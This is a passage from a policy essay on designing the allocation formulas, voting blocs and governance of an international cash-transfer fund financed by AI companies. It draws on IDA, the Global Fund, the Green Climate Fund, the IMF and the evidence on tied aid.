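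Caps and minimum payments apply automatically once they are set, but they can change the result a great deal. IDA limits any one country to 7 percent of the money it allocates by country. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so a worldwide fund with that cap would pay each Indian less than half of what it paid everyone else. IDA's minimum of about $20 million a year comes to roughly $2,000 for each person in Tuvalu. If officials could grant or withhold that money, it would be a small price for Tuvalu's vote in the General Assembly, which counts as much as India's. Because the minimum is automatic, they can't offer it in exchange for the vote.

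### Fewer inputs, or different ones

The simplest rule is an equal payment per person. It would give Avaria $200 million, Belona $300 million and Costria $500 million, and nobody would have to judge their governments. Population figures can still be disputed. Nigerian politicians have long fought over their country's censuses, partly because population helps determine each state's share of oil revenue. A fund would do better to use the UN's population estimates than to accept each government's own count.

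The World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, published a much larger plan based on this rule in June 2026. *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Global Justice Fund that would tax the world's highest incomes and largest fortunes, build up a sovereign wealth fund, and pay "country dividends" to governments in proportion to population. The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* puts the dividends at about €1,900 per person a year at their peak, around 2030 to 2040. Rich countries would receive them too. Over the rest of the century, the dividends would average 8.8 percent of output in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2 percent in North America and Oceania.

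The plan then brings back much of the discretion that equal payments remove, because the dividends would carry "strong conditionalities" on climate investment and emissions, health and education spending, and inequality within each country. The project intends to rely mostly on measured outcomes, which are harder to skew than staff opinions. But someone would still have to decide whether a government that narrowly missed its emissions target because of a drought should lose its money, and a powerful state could pressure whoever decided. A fund could keep the equal payments and drop most of the conditions, but this would let some governments spend the money badly.

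The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, has spent years on a rule for money that does not yet exist. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires it to share the proceeds of mining equitably, with particular attention to developing countries. In the International Seabed Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021), its finance committee compared three formulas and found that this one produced the least inequality, though not by much:

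weight = √[(average income ÷ own income)^η × share of population]

Both incomes are per person. The number η (the Greek letter eta) sets how strongly the rule favours poorer countries, and the committee used 1. As with IDA, each country's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For the invented countries, the results are:

| Country | Equal payment per person | IDA formula, equal ratings | Seabed formula |
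|---|---|---|---|
| Avaria | $200 million | $217 million | $349 million |
| Belona | $300 million | $299 million | $302 million |
| Costria | $500 million | $484 million | $349 million |

The seabed formula favours the poor much more than IDA's does, and it needs no ratings. It gives $17.45 to each Avarian and $6.98 to each Costrian. But the square root also reduces the amount per person in countries with large populations, whatever their income. If Costria split into two equal countries, their combined weight would be 41 percent higher than Costria's. India has 20.5 percent of the people in the Authority's member states and would get 7.2 percent of the money, compared with 27.7 percent without the square root.

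The more heavily a formula weights income, the more there is to gain from manipulating income figures, and the more disruptive honest revisions become. When Nigeria updated its economic statistics in 2014, its recorded output rose by 89 percent. A revision that size would reduce a country's weight by 8 percent under IDA's formula and by 27 percent under the seabed formula. Averaging several years of data makes the change more gradual.

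The committee worried that direct payments might be too small to be useful. If there were $500 million to share, Tuvalu would get about $62,500 and Monaco about $500. Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, has published research that also describes the likely payments to developing countries as "token". The alternative is a common fund for things like ocean research, but someone would then have to choose the projects. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), members were still discussing in July whether to distribute the money directly and whether to attach conditions to its use. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reports that the Authority's March session approved no mining either.

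The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a rule that leaves almost no discretion over shares and still gives most of the money to rich countries. The IMF occasionally creates special drawing rights, a reserve asset that governments can exchange for dollars or other major currencies, and distributes them in proportion to each member's quota. Quotas roughly follow the size of a country's economy. In August 2021 the IMF created $650 billion worth. The United States received about $113 billion, and all low-income countries together received about $21 billion. Per person, the allocation was about $340 in the United States and less than $10 in Malawi.

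No government had to bargain for its share of that distribution, although the IMF blocked access for a few whose legitimacy its members disputed. But a new distribution needs 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has more than 15 percent. It could therefore stop everyone's payment, but not Malawi's alone. This makes the veto much harder to use against one country, since it would also hurt American allies.

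### How the Global Fund adjusts its results

The Global Fund, which pays for work against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, starts from need when it allocates money. Its *Description of the Grant Cycle 8 Allocation Methodology* (2026) explains the formula for 2026 to 2028. The formula first divides the money among the diseases, with 49.6 percent for HIV, 18.6 percent for tuberculosis and 31.8 percent for malaria. Within each disease, it multiplies a country's share of the total burden by a number between 0 and 1 for economic capacity, then rescales the results to add up to the available money. The number is 1 for the poorest countries and falls gradually as income rises. Avaria, Belona and Costria would all score 1, so their shares at this stage would depend only on disease burden.

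For malaria, the Global Fund mostly uses case and death rates from 2000 to 2004. These figures show how badly malaria would spread without today's nets and medicines, so a country does not lose funding by controlling it. Current governments also cannot inflate them.

The formula then applies a minimum of $500,000 per disease, limits any country to 7.5 percent of the total, partly accounts for other donors' money and softens steep cuts. After that, a staff panel adjusts the amounts for factors such as gaps in treatment, the risk environment and how well a country has used earlier grants. Staff report every change to a committee of the board, but the full board gets a report only of changes greater than both $5 million and 15 percent. Staff could cut a $300 million allocation by 14 percent, or $42 million, without triggering a report to the full board.

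The latest round shows how much these choices matter when money is short. The Global Fund (2026) allocated $10.783 billion, 17.9 percent less than in the previous round, with the smallest cuts for low-income countries and those in difficult conditions. Djoko Kamgain (2026) describes the choices as "politically shaped" and cites larger cuts for India, Guatemala and South Africa. But the Global Fund had already announced that it would move money from richer recipients to poorer ones. That was a political choice about priorities, not evidence that anyone punished South Africa for its foreign policy.

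### Whether formulas reduce influence

The best evidence comes from the World Bank's board, where most countries get a seat only rarely. Morrison (2013), in *Membership no longer has its privileges*, found that board members received more IDA money than other countries before 1989. The advantage then disappeared as the ratings came to count for more. Morrison also looked for signs that board members got better ratings and found none, during or after the Cold War.

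The end of the Cold War could also explain the change, because the advantage disappeared at the same time. The World Bank's other main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), offers a comparison because it has no equivalent formula, though it serves mostly middle-income countries. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* found that developing countries on the board could expect more than twice as much from the IBRD as countries off it, an average bonus of $60 million, but found no significant effect at IDA. The same directors sit on both boards, so IDA's formula probably explains some of the gap. Differences between poor and middle-income borrowers may also contribute.

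The formula probably made it harder, but not impossible, for the United States, IDA's largest shareholder, to influence lending. Morrison's findings do not rule out such influence, because he studied countries with seats on the board, and an American ally can benefit without one. Andersen, Hansen and Markussen found that IDA's lending in the 1990s still favoured countries that voted with the United States on matters the State Department considered important.

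Researchers know less about whether the ratings favour allies. Denly, in *Institutional Autonomy and Donor Strategic Interest in Multilateral Aid*, notes that the Bank's staff started the ratings without member governments asking for them, and that regional development banks later copied the idea. This is mildly reassuring, but staff who want to keep a powerful member happy may shade their advice without instructions, as they seem to do with loan conditions. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, set out a mathematical model in which staff tilt their recommendations towards the most powerful state even though their aims differ from that state's. The model explains why biased ratings are plausible, but a test would have to compare allies' scores with those of similar non-allies.

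The World Bank has already had one scandal over country scores. Its yearly *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy they made it to start and run a company. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership, which raised China from 85th place to 78th. At the time, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale also described improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The Bank then abandoned the ranking.

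Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and head of the IMF when the report came out, rejected its findings about her. The IMF's board reviewed the case and kept her on, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The Bank had published the altered data and did not admit to irregularities until 2020.

The *Doing Business* case is a warning against putting prestigious indexes into a formula, even though the index did not allocate IDA's money and China had stopped borrowing from IDA long before. Staff could change a country's ranking by revising a few technical answers that hardly any reader would examine. The pressure to revise them came from inside an organisation that wanted something from the country it was scoring, and a fund that both rated governments and asked them for contributions would have the same conflict of interest. Population,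 income and child mortality are safer inputs, because several organisations estimate them for other purposes and a strange figure is more likely to stand out.

### Crises and bad government

The main objection to formulas is that they take too little account of events. A rule based on five-year averages would pay Avaria the same amount after an earthquake as before it. It would also keep paying a government that had begun to steal the money. Officials with discretion can respond in both cases, and a fund that could not respond might quickly lose public support.

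For crises, a fund can set aside a small reserve outside the formula. IDA's Crisis Response Window has $3.7 billion of the $100 billion. Its rules are strictest for public health emergencies, where it can pay only if the affected country has declared a national emergency and the World Health Organization has declared an international one. It can also pay earlier for some disease outbreaks, up to $25 million per country for each event. The rules for natural disasters are looser, and severity data are important but not decisive.

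A small reserve would do limited harm even if it were badly run. Suppose the fund for the three invented countries kept back 5 percent, or $50 million, and let no country take more than half of that. Avaria's formula payment would fall to $206 million, and officials could add at most $25 million, or 12 percent, as a favour. By comparison, inflating its rating from 3.2 to 3.6 would have added 30 percent. The fund could return any unspent reserve to the formula at the end of each year, so that officials did not accumulate money to bargain with.

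The fund should publish its reasons for refusing requests as well as for granting them. Someone who wanted to punish Belona would rule that its flood was not severe enough, and only a comparison with floods elsewhere would reveal the unequal treatment. The drawback of a small reserve is that $25 million will not rebuild a city. After a large disaster, Avaria would still need humanitarian aid from others, on whatever terms they offered.

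Bad government is harder to account for in the formula. IDA includes governance partly because Burnside and Dollar reported in 2000 that aid raised growth only in countries with good economic policies. Easterly, Levine and Roodman repeated the analysis with more data, and the result did not hold. The evidence is too weak to justify a particular exponent, though better-run countries may well use money better. Cubing the rating also penalizes people who did not choose their government. At equal population and income, a country rated 2.0 gets only a quarter as much as one rated 3.2. IDA has had to soften this penalty by topping up payments to some countries in intense conflict, at most to the level that a rating of 2.5 would earn.

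When cash goes straight to households, the quality of a government mainly affects whether the money arrives. Bad government is therefore a reason to change how the money is paid, but not to decide that the country's people deserve less. If theft made every payment method unsafe, the fund could hold the country's share in a separate account until it found a safe one. If it redistributed the money immediately, the other recipients would benefit from keeping the country's payments suspended.

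### Who may change the formula

A contributor that cannot influence the ratings may try to change the formula. At IDA, representatives of the contributor governments agree on changes during each replenishment, usually every three years, so a large contributor can discuss the formula's exponent and its own pledge in the same meeting. IDA has mostly used replenishments to raise its minimum payments and make the formula more favorable to fragile states, so the risk may have been smaller in practice than this arrangement suggests.

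The Global Fund separates the two decisions better. According to its *Allocation Methodology for the 2026-2028 allocation period (Grant Cycle 8)* (2024), the board adopted the formula in November 2024 and left the total to be decided a year later, after contributors had made their pledges. Nobody voting on the formula could know exactly how much money it would bring a particular country, but they could make a good guess. The Global Fund's *Allocation Methodology for Grant Cycle 8* (2024), the paper for that meeting, modelled the effects on each region at four levels of funding.

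A committee of the board decides what the Global Fund calls "technical parameters", including the curve for economic capacity. The change to that curve would have moved $185 million to low-income countries if total funding had stayed at $13.1 billion. It was probably a good change, but a decision of that size is more than technical. The board later also let staff move up to 2 percent of the money between diseases. They moved 1 percent, about $108 million, to limit cuts to malaria programmes in poorer countries.

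An AI-funded transfer program could write the formula's variables, exponents and data sources into its charter and require both contributors and recipients to approve any change. It could also delay changes until a full funding period had passed. A government in a dispute with Malawi this year would gain little from a formula that took effect four years later, by which time it might have settled the dispute or lost an election. The delay would also prolong honest mistakes, so the charter would need a quicker procedure for correcting faulty data, run by statisticians with no say over the exponents.

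## Dividing votes and appointments

If contributors and recipients must both approve a change to the formula, either group can block it. This protects a fair formula from a powerful state that wants to rewrite it. But if the board must also approve each payment under the same rule, either group can hold up Malawi's money. The table shows who can block a decision in several existing bodies when members can't agree and the decision goes to a vote, assuming everyone attends and votes.

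| Body | What a decision needs | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank and IMF, treaty changes | 85 percent of votes, weighted mainly by shares or economic size | Any state with more than 15 percent |
| UN General Assembly, important questions | 129 of 193 states | 65 states |
| Multilateral Fund | 10 of 14 members, with at least 4 from each bloc of 7 | 4 in one bloc, or 5 across both |
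| Global Environment Facility | 60 percent of countries and 60 percent of contributions | Holders of more than 40 percent of either |
| Green Climate Fund | 20 of 24 members, with at most 3 against in each bloc of 12 | 4 in one bloc, or 5 across both |
| Global Fund | 7 of 10 members in each bloc | 4 in one bloc |
| Adaptation Fund | 11 of 16 members | 6 members |

### Votes by money or by country

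Amending the founding treaty of either the World Bank or the IMF requires 85 percent of the votes. The United States has about 16 percent at each, so it can block an amendment but cannot force one through. The threshold at the World Bank used to be 80 percent. In the 1980s, when Japan's share was rising and the American share was about to fall below 20 percent, members raised the threshold to 85 percent, which preserved the American veto.

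Allies can also form a veto by combining their votes. At the IMF, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy together have about 16 percent of the votes, which is enough, while Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa fall just short with about 14 percent. Loans need only half the votes, so no single state can veto a loan. The G7 countries and the rest of the European Union together hold a little over half, so they could approve or reject any loan if they all agreed.

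Allocating votes by contribution would work badly for an AI-financed fund, because one founding gift could outweigh all later contributions combined. If a company gave $74 billion and governments then added $10 billion, whoever held the company's votes would have 88 percent of the total.

Giving each country one vote has the opposite problem. The 129 smallest UN members have about 8 percent of the world's people but could pass any resolution in the General Assembly. The 65 smallest, with about 1 percent, could block an important one. A rich state could look for a blocking group among countries as small as Tuvalu, or bypass the vote by earmarking its money.

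### Two blocs

Under a double majority rule, a decision needs a majority in each of two groups, usually contributors and recipients. The Multilateral Fund has used this rule since the early 1990s. It pays developing countries to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, developing countries choose seven members of the fund's board and the other countries choose seven.

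A contested decision needs two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of each group. Four recipients can block a decision that the ten other members support. Three contributors can do the same if they persuade two recipients to join them. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* describes the rule as ensuring that neither donors nor recipients dominate. The rule does prevent either group from imposing a decision on the other, but a united group can still block any decision.

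The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, counts both countries and their contributions when it votes. It began inside the World Bank, with votes based on shares in the Bank. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025) explains that governments replaced this system in 1994 after developing countries called for democratic decisions. The current *Rules of Procedure for the GEF Council* (2024) require support from 60 percent of the participating countries and from countries that have given 60 percent of the money. Both percentages are of the total, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

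Because the rule counts all past contributions, a state keeps much of its voting weight after it stops paying. Suppose a state has given $3 billion of the $20 billion a fund has ever received, or 15 percent. If it gives nothing in the next round and others give $5 billion, it still has 12 percent. A government therefore has less need to keep paying to protect its votes, but the rule also stops a new contributor from gaining a large share of the votes with one pledge.

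The Global Fund gives votes to people who do not represent governments as well as to those who do. Under its bylaws (2022), the contributors' bloc has eight seats for donors, one for private foundations and one for companies. The recipients' bloc has seven seats for developing countries, two for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and one for people living with the diseases. A motion needs two thirds of those present in each bloc, which is seven if all ten attend. The United States has its own seat, so it would then need three allies to block a motion. It could, for example, join with Japan, the United Kingdom and the seat that Canada, Switzerland and Australia share (Global Fund, *Constituencies*). If only six contributors attended, the fewest the bylaws allow, the motion would need four of them, and the United States could block it with two allies.

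The seven developing-country seats can pass a motion in their bloc without the three NGO and patient seats. Those three can block a motion only if at least one government joins them, so their votes matter most when governments disagree. They may still influence governments by speaking at the meeting, even when their votes cannot change the result.

### A majority for developing countries

The Adaptation Fund gives recipients the strongest position. Developing countries hold 11 of the 16 seats, according to the fund. When consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members present, which is 11 at a full meeting. The developing countries can then pass a decision without the contributors, but only if all 11 agree, so the other five members can block it by winning over one of them.

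With a majority this narrow, a contributor could stop a grant by winning over a single member, perhaps by offering that member's government a favour unrelated to the fund. Spreading the recipients' votes over more seats would help only if it also gave them more votes than they needed. With 13 of 16 seats, for instance, they could lose two members and still win.

Empty seats can have the same effect. In September 2026, three of the Adaptation Fund's seats were vacant, including both seats reserved for the richer countries listed in the UN climate treaty. Thirteen members remained, so a decision needed nine votes, and Spain and Italy would have needed three allies to block one. One of the other eleven members, South Korea, holds an Asia-Pacific seat but is not a typical recipient, since it also contributes money.

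### What happens if nobody agrees

The power to block a decision is useful only to those who prefer what happens without it. The Global Fund's board has two blocs, one of contributors and one on the recipients' side, and it can decide without a formal vote by giving members a chance to object. Under this procedure, a motion to fund a country fails if four members of either bloc object, but a motion *not* to fund it fails only if four members of each bloc object. Four contributors can therefore stop a grant, while all ten members on the recipients' side can't stop a refusal unless four contributors also object.

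A fund has good reason to make refusal easier, because it can approve a delayed grant later but may never recover stolen money. In a fund that paid by formula, though, the same rule would let contributors hold back Malawi's payment. The charter could instead make payments continue unless two thirds of each bloc voted to stop them. A government in a dispute with Malawi would then have to persuade seven of ten contributors and seven of ten recipients, rather than only four contributors.

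Reversing the default would also protect bad governments. Four friendly recipients could keep money flowing to a minister who was stealing it. An outside auditor with the power to suspend spending would limit the damage, and each suspension could lapse after 90 days unless both blocs voted to extend it. The default seems more important than the exact size of the majority, because it determines whether four votes can block a payment or keep it going.

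### Deadlock at the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund finances climate projects in developing countries. Half of its 24 board members come from developed countries and half from developing ones. Until 2019 the board had no voting procedure, so each member could in effect veto any decision. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* reports that the British member refused to back grants for Argentina and Paraguay in 2017, and that the American member blocked a Chinese project in 2018. By then the United States had gone back on $2 billion of its pledge, but it could still block projects. Nobody has shown that either government was seeking an unrelated favour.

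The worst meeting came in July 2018, when the board approved no projects and the executive director resigned. Devex's *At the UN's Green Climate Fund, the honeymoon is over* called it "calamitous". Part of the trouble was the absence of the co-chair from the developing countries, which a voting rule would not have prevented. Devex's *In Bahrain, UN Green Climate Fund board meeting* reports that members tried again at a later meeting to agree on a voting system and failed.

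Some developing countries feared that votes would be worse than deadlock. According to the Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the negotiations, the Egyptian member objected that nobody had shown the lack of a voting rule to be a significant problem. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran were the last to hold out. Their worry had some basis, because the developing countries' half of the board is more varied than the contributors' half. China and Chad, for example, want different things, so contributors might find it easier to win over a few developing-country members than recipients would to win over a few contributors.

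Under the rule that the Green Climate Fund adopted in July 2019, a decision needs the support of four fifths of the members voting and fails if four from either bloc oppose it. Some matters still require consensus, including any policy on financial terms that would exclude particular developing countries and any contributions policy that allows geographic restrictions. One member can therefore stop the board from letting contributors choose where their money goes. A veto is sensible here because it protects the common pool and cannot hold up an ordinary project.

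The Green Climate Fund has grown a great deal since then. It approved more financing in 2026 than in any earlier year, according to its *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026). The end of the veto may have contributed, but so may larger pledges and changes in how staff process projects.

### Whether the board changes who gets the money

Official evaluations provide little evidence about political bias. In 2012 the consultancy ICF assessed the Multilateral Fund for the members of the Montreal Protocol and judged it effective, which fits the rapid decline in ozone-damaging chemicals. The consultancy TANGO International and ODI, a research institute, found in 2015 that the Adaptation Fund worked efficiently but lacked a dependable income. Neither evaluation tested whether a large contributor's allies got more money than otherwise similar countries.

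A board with a developing-country majority evidently need not be slow to pay out money. Joe Thwaites of the World Resources Institute calculated that the Green Climate Fund had paid out 10 percent of the money it approved in its first four years, compared with 26 percent for the Global Environment Facility and 42 percent for the Adaptation Fund, whose board has such a majority. But Thwaites attributed part of the Green Climate Fund's delay to partner organisations, such as the World Bank, which took three and a half years to go from accreditation to signing project deals. The three funds also pay for projects of very different sizes.

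Voting rules seem related to how well a body rewards competent government. Among 46 international organisations that give aid, those that decide by majority have responded more to improvements in a recipient's civil service than those that seek consensus. For each one-point improvement on a scale from 0 to 4, the consensus-seeking organisations committed roughly 30 to 40 percent less to the country than the others did. One explanation is that a contributor with a veto can insist on funding its favourite recipient, however badly run. Under majority rule it needs a coalition, and the other members prefer partners whose recipients will use the money well.

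Organisations rarely change their voting rules, so the difference in that comparison could come from something else about those that choose majority voting. A majority can also leave the minority's preferred countries with little. And a body that rewards a competent civil service may still favour allies.

Nobody appears to have measured whether a double majority reduces political bias. The World Bank's two lending arms, described earlier, have the same directors but different formulas, so they provide evidence only about formulas. A good test would repeat the Security Council comparison for the Multilateral Fund, the Global Fund and a lender with weighted votes. Until someone does this, the case for equal blocs rests on their voting arithmetic and on the fact that such funds have worked for decades.

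### Choosing the people who run the fund

A state that lacks the votes to decide a matter can try to choose the official who prepares it for a vote. The World Bank's directors elect its president by a simple majority, and the United States does not hold a majority of the votes. Every president has still been American, because European governments have backed the American candidate and the United States has backed a European to run the IMF. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, then Nigeria's finance minister, stood against the American nominee, Jim Yong Kim, in 2012 and lost. UNICEF's American directors were not elected, because the UN secretary-general appoints the agency's director after consulting its board.

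Other funds have better procedures. The Global Fund's bylaws require its board to choose an executive director on merit, in a "non-political, open and competitive manner", for a four-year term. This standard is hard to enforce, but a candidate also needs seven votes in each bloc, so no contributor can impose a candidate. At the Global Environment Facility, the chief executive serves a four-year term, can serve a second, and can lose the job only "for cause".

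A director who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever can block it, particularly in the last year or two of the first. A single term of six or seven years would remove that reason, although the fund would lose good directors sooner and would have less control over a poor one.

The Green Climate Fund's board elects its senior officials by secret ballot. Members vote in rounds, dropping the least popular candidate each time, until one has two thirds of the ballots. Independent observers watch the count, and the board never learns the vote totals. This makes votes harder to buy, as in Security Council elections. The board must then confirm the winner by consensus, which could let a single member veto the result. Under the Green Climate Fund's *B.32/10*, the board votes under its ordinary rule if a member still objects after consultations. That vote is recorded by name, so members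 lose some of their secrecy in disputed appointments, where they need it most.

Control over staff is easier to overlook. The founding instrument in Global Environment Facility (2023) lets the chief executive hire and dismiss staff, but some of them are on loan from the World Bank and two UN agencies. These organisations also carry out projects with the facility's money, and an employee who expects to return to the World Bank may hesitate to criticise its proposals. Staff on loan from a contributor government would have a similar difficulty, so a new fund could refuse to accept them.

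Whoever sets the agenda can keep an awkward question away from the board. At the Global Environment Facility, the chief executive and an elected co-chair draft the agenda together, but any member can add an item with 14 days' notice, and unfinished items automatically carry over to the next meeting. These rules make it harder to keep a complaint from being discussed. However, a formal vote can't be held until the meeting after the motion is received, and the council normally meets only twice a year. A government could therefore delay Malawi's grant by about six months by refusing to join a consensus.

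The Green Climate Fund's co-chairs, one from each bloc, decide together whether efforts to reach consensus have failed and which draft goes to a vote. Either could delay a vote by insisting that talks continue. At the Global Fund, the chair and vice-chair can take urgent decisions between meetings, and if they disagree, the chair decides alone. The two posts switch between blocs every three years, so neither bloc always has the final say.

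### Technical reviewers

Expert reviewers can protect a board from pressure, since a member who wants to reject a sound proposal has to contradict them publicly. They can also hide pressure if a contributor influences who is chosen. The Global Fund's Technical Review Panel consists of independent experts who judge whether a country's plan for using the fund's money makes sense. The board appoints them, but the fund's staff coordinate the search and recommend candidates, so staff can shape the panel without having a vote.

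The panel makes recommendations, but the board has the final say on funding, and the allocation formula has already set how much a country can get. The panel can still delay a country by asking for changes to its plan. In a fund that sends cash by formula, reviewers would have less to do and would mainly check whether a payment method is safe.

Drawing reviewers by lot would limit a contributor's influence on them. Suppose a contributor placed 20 sympathetic experts in a pool of 100. If staff chose the five reviewers for each case, all five could be sympathetic, whereas a random draw would have about a 5 percent chance of producing a sympathetic majority. The pool would need enough specialists, since a panel on mobile payments should include somebody who understands them.

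### When contributors are outvoted

The usual objection to giving recipients so much power is that contributors will leave, and sometimes they do. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, when it was paying a quarter of the budget, and the United Kingdom left a year later. Both complained that the majority had politicised the agency, and the United States also objected that members who paid little towards the budget supported increasing it. The United Kingdom rejoined in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

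A contributor can get much of what it wants without leaving. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut the US share of the UN budget from 25 to 20 percent unless members got votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The General Assembly did not agree to weighted votes, but in 1986 it adopted a procedure for deciding the budget by consensus, which gave the largest contributor something close to a veto.

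Having a say does not guarantee that a contributor will stay. The United States had a seat on the Green Climate Fund's board and could block decisions with three allies, but it gave up the seat and withdrew in January 2026 because the fund's purpose conflicted with the administration's policies. The fund still approved a record amount that year, largely from money others had already pledged. More than twenty governments have contributed to the Adaptation Fund even though they are in the minority there. They have given it far less than they have given the Green Climate Fund, which suggests that contributors respond to weak control partly by paying less, though the Adaptation Fund was always meant to be smaller.

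The link between money and seats can be direct. The Global Fund's *Board Decisions* created a non-voting seat for governments that had each pledged at least $10 million but belonged to no voting group, and asked the donors to find a way to bring in those that gave enough in two successive rounds. This encourages new contributors, but it also treats a vote as something governments can earn by giving money.

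A fund that owns its assets does not depend on new pledges, so it has less reason to give contributors half the votes. It could offer them a quarter, with no power to block payments, and accept that some would not contribute. The founder can bargain over the charter only before transferring the shares. If the founder leaves afterward, the fund loses only their future gifts.

The charter must also prevent the founder from getting the assets back. If the Global Fund closes, its bylaws return its assets to the donors, to spend on similar objectives. That is reasonable for a body that spends most of what it receives, but in a fund with a large endowment it would give contributors a reason to close the fund. The charter should instead send the assets to another independent body with the same purpose. It should also require a court to approve the closure, as the Swiss supervisory authority must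 approve the closure of the Global Fund.

### Who speaks for people under unelected governments

Most recipient seats go to governments, and some of those governments do not represent their people. Under the Global Fund's voting rules, four autocracies in a bloc of ten could stop the board from tightening an audit. Excluding autocracies would punish their citizens and require someone to decide which governments are legitimate. The UN has found such decisions hard. After the coup in Myanmar and the Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan in 2021, its credentials committee repeatedly put off deciding who should represent the two countries.

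Part of the answer is to give NGOs and patients votes, as the Global Fund does on its board. Aidspan's *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* called the NGOs' voting role "innovative and admired" when the fund began, though Aidspan, an independent watchdog, thought the board did its routine work badly. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* places NGOs and patients in the same group as the governments that run the programmes. Their votes give them more influence than an observer would have, but they may hesitate to oppose a government whose permission they need to work. A government that jails its critics can also decide which organisations may register. Exiles can speak more freely, but they may depend on a contributor for money or a visa.

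A fund that pays households already has a list of people with a direct interest in its decisions. It could choose 200 recipients in each country at random and ask them by phone whether payments arrive in full or an official takes a cut. The result would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the result from asking every recipient. The fund could then appoint delegates to vote according to the answers. In a dangerous country, it would have to combine the results with those from other countries before publishing them, and even then a government that controlled the phone network might identify the people who answered.

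Every recipient country could have the same arrangement, so that nobody would have to label a government unelected. Five of the ten recipient seats could go to governments and five to delegates for the households. A motion would need seven votes, so neither half could pass one without support from the other, and four household delegates could block a change that made theft easier.

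## Keeping contributing companies from profiting by the transfers

Household delegates could help catch an official who takes a cut of the payments, but a company can profit from a transfer without breaking any rule. Suppose an AI company gives a fund $100 million for clinics in Malawi. If the clinics must spend much of it on the company's software, that money returns to the company as sales. The company could instead donate the software and decide for itself how much the donation is worth. It could also press the fund to adopt a technical standard that only its products meet, or sit on the board that chooses suppliers.

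If a contributing company wins an open competition because its software is the best value, the clinics gain from the sale too. The harm comes when the company wins because of its contribution, with an offer that would otherwise have lost. Governments have long sought this advantage for their own exporters, mostly through tied aid, so there is a good deal of evidence about what it costs.

### What tying does to the price

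The usual estimate is that tying raises costs by 15 to 30 percent. At those mark-ups, $100 of tied aid buys what a free buyer could get for:

$100 ÷ 1.15 = $87

$100 ÷ 1.30 = $77

*The Developmental Effectiveness of Untied Aid* (Clay, Geddes and colleagues, 2008) traced the estimate to a 1991 review by the economist Catrinus Jepma, which covered studies from 1960 to 1990. Jepma regarded such figures as rough approximations. To measure a mark-up, researchers have to know what the recipient would otherwise have bought and at what price. If Malawi had been planning to buy American tractors anyway, tying American aid to their purchase may cost it nothing.

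Later studies have mostly found similar mark-ups, though one that asked project managers for estimates got 5 to 25 percent. The mark-up can be much higher in individual cases. *Aid-tying and the Real Value of Foreign Assistance* (1991) found that tied projects in Sudan cost on average 74 percent more than they would have at international prices, so $100 of aid bought about $57 worth of goods and services. This aid came as loans, and Sudan would have done better to borrow commercially and shop around.

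The range may be too low for AI. *How tied aid affects the cost of aid-funded projects in Ghana* (Osei, 2003) found a significant mark-up on the inputs for a power project, and Clay and colleagues report that mark-ups are especially high for one-off purchases and for products with more technology. A custom AI system for a health ministry would be both, and it would have no obvious market price to compare with.

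Clay and colleagues found that tying aid does little for the donor's economy as a whole, though particular firms can gain a lot. Tying should therefore tempt a company more than a country. When a government ties its aid, taxpayers pay and an exporter profits, whereas an AI company that tied its own gift would get its own money back. Donors argue that tying keeps up support for aid at home, and a donor that ships a generator at least knows that no minister pocketed the money.

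### American food aid

American food aid is an unusually strict form of tied aid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Food Assistance Primer* (2026), most of the programmes that Congress authorises through farm bills must use American commodities and follow laws that reserve part of the cargo for American ships. GAO (2015), the federal audit office, found that the shipping rules raised the cost of shipping food aid by 23 percent, or $107 million, between April 2011 and September 2014.

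Small differences in how agencies apply such a rule can greatly change its cost. USAID, the American aid agency, and the Department of Agriculture both had to send half their cargo on American ships. Agri-Pulse's *Food aid shipping costs vary by agency* (2015) reported that the rules added 16 percent to USAID's shipping costs but 36 percent to the department's. USAID could meet the target across all its shipments, so it was free to use American ships where they were cheapest. A court order required the department to meet the target separately for each country.

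The largest programme, Food for Peace, has since moved from USAID to the Department of Agriculture. The Better World Campaign reports that all its food must now come from American farms, that none of its money may fund cash or vouchers, and that at least half of the money must be spent on American commodities and ocean freight. Clay and colleagues cite research showing that food bought locally typically costs 40 percent less than food delivered from donor countries. Shipped food is still useful where local markets have run out of food.

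Tying can also affect who gets the aid. The first seven countries under the new arrangement include Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where hunger is severe, but also El Salvador and Guatemala. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Revamped Food for Peace Bypasses the Countries Closest to Famine* points out that South Sudan, Somalia and Gaza were missing. Gawel's *New PL480 Rules* (2026) reports that the department's criteria could favour countries that better serve American farm interests. A former manager of the programme told Gawel that "the person on the receiving end is a means to an end." An AI company that chose recipients for their promise as future customers would be treating them in much the same way.

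### Untied on paper

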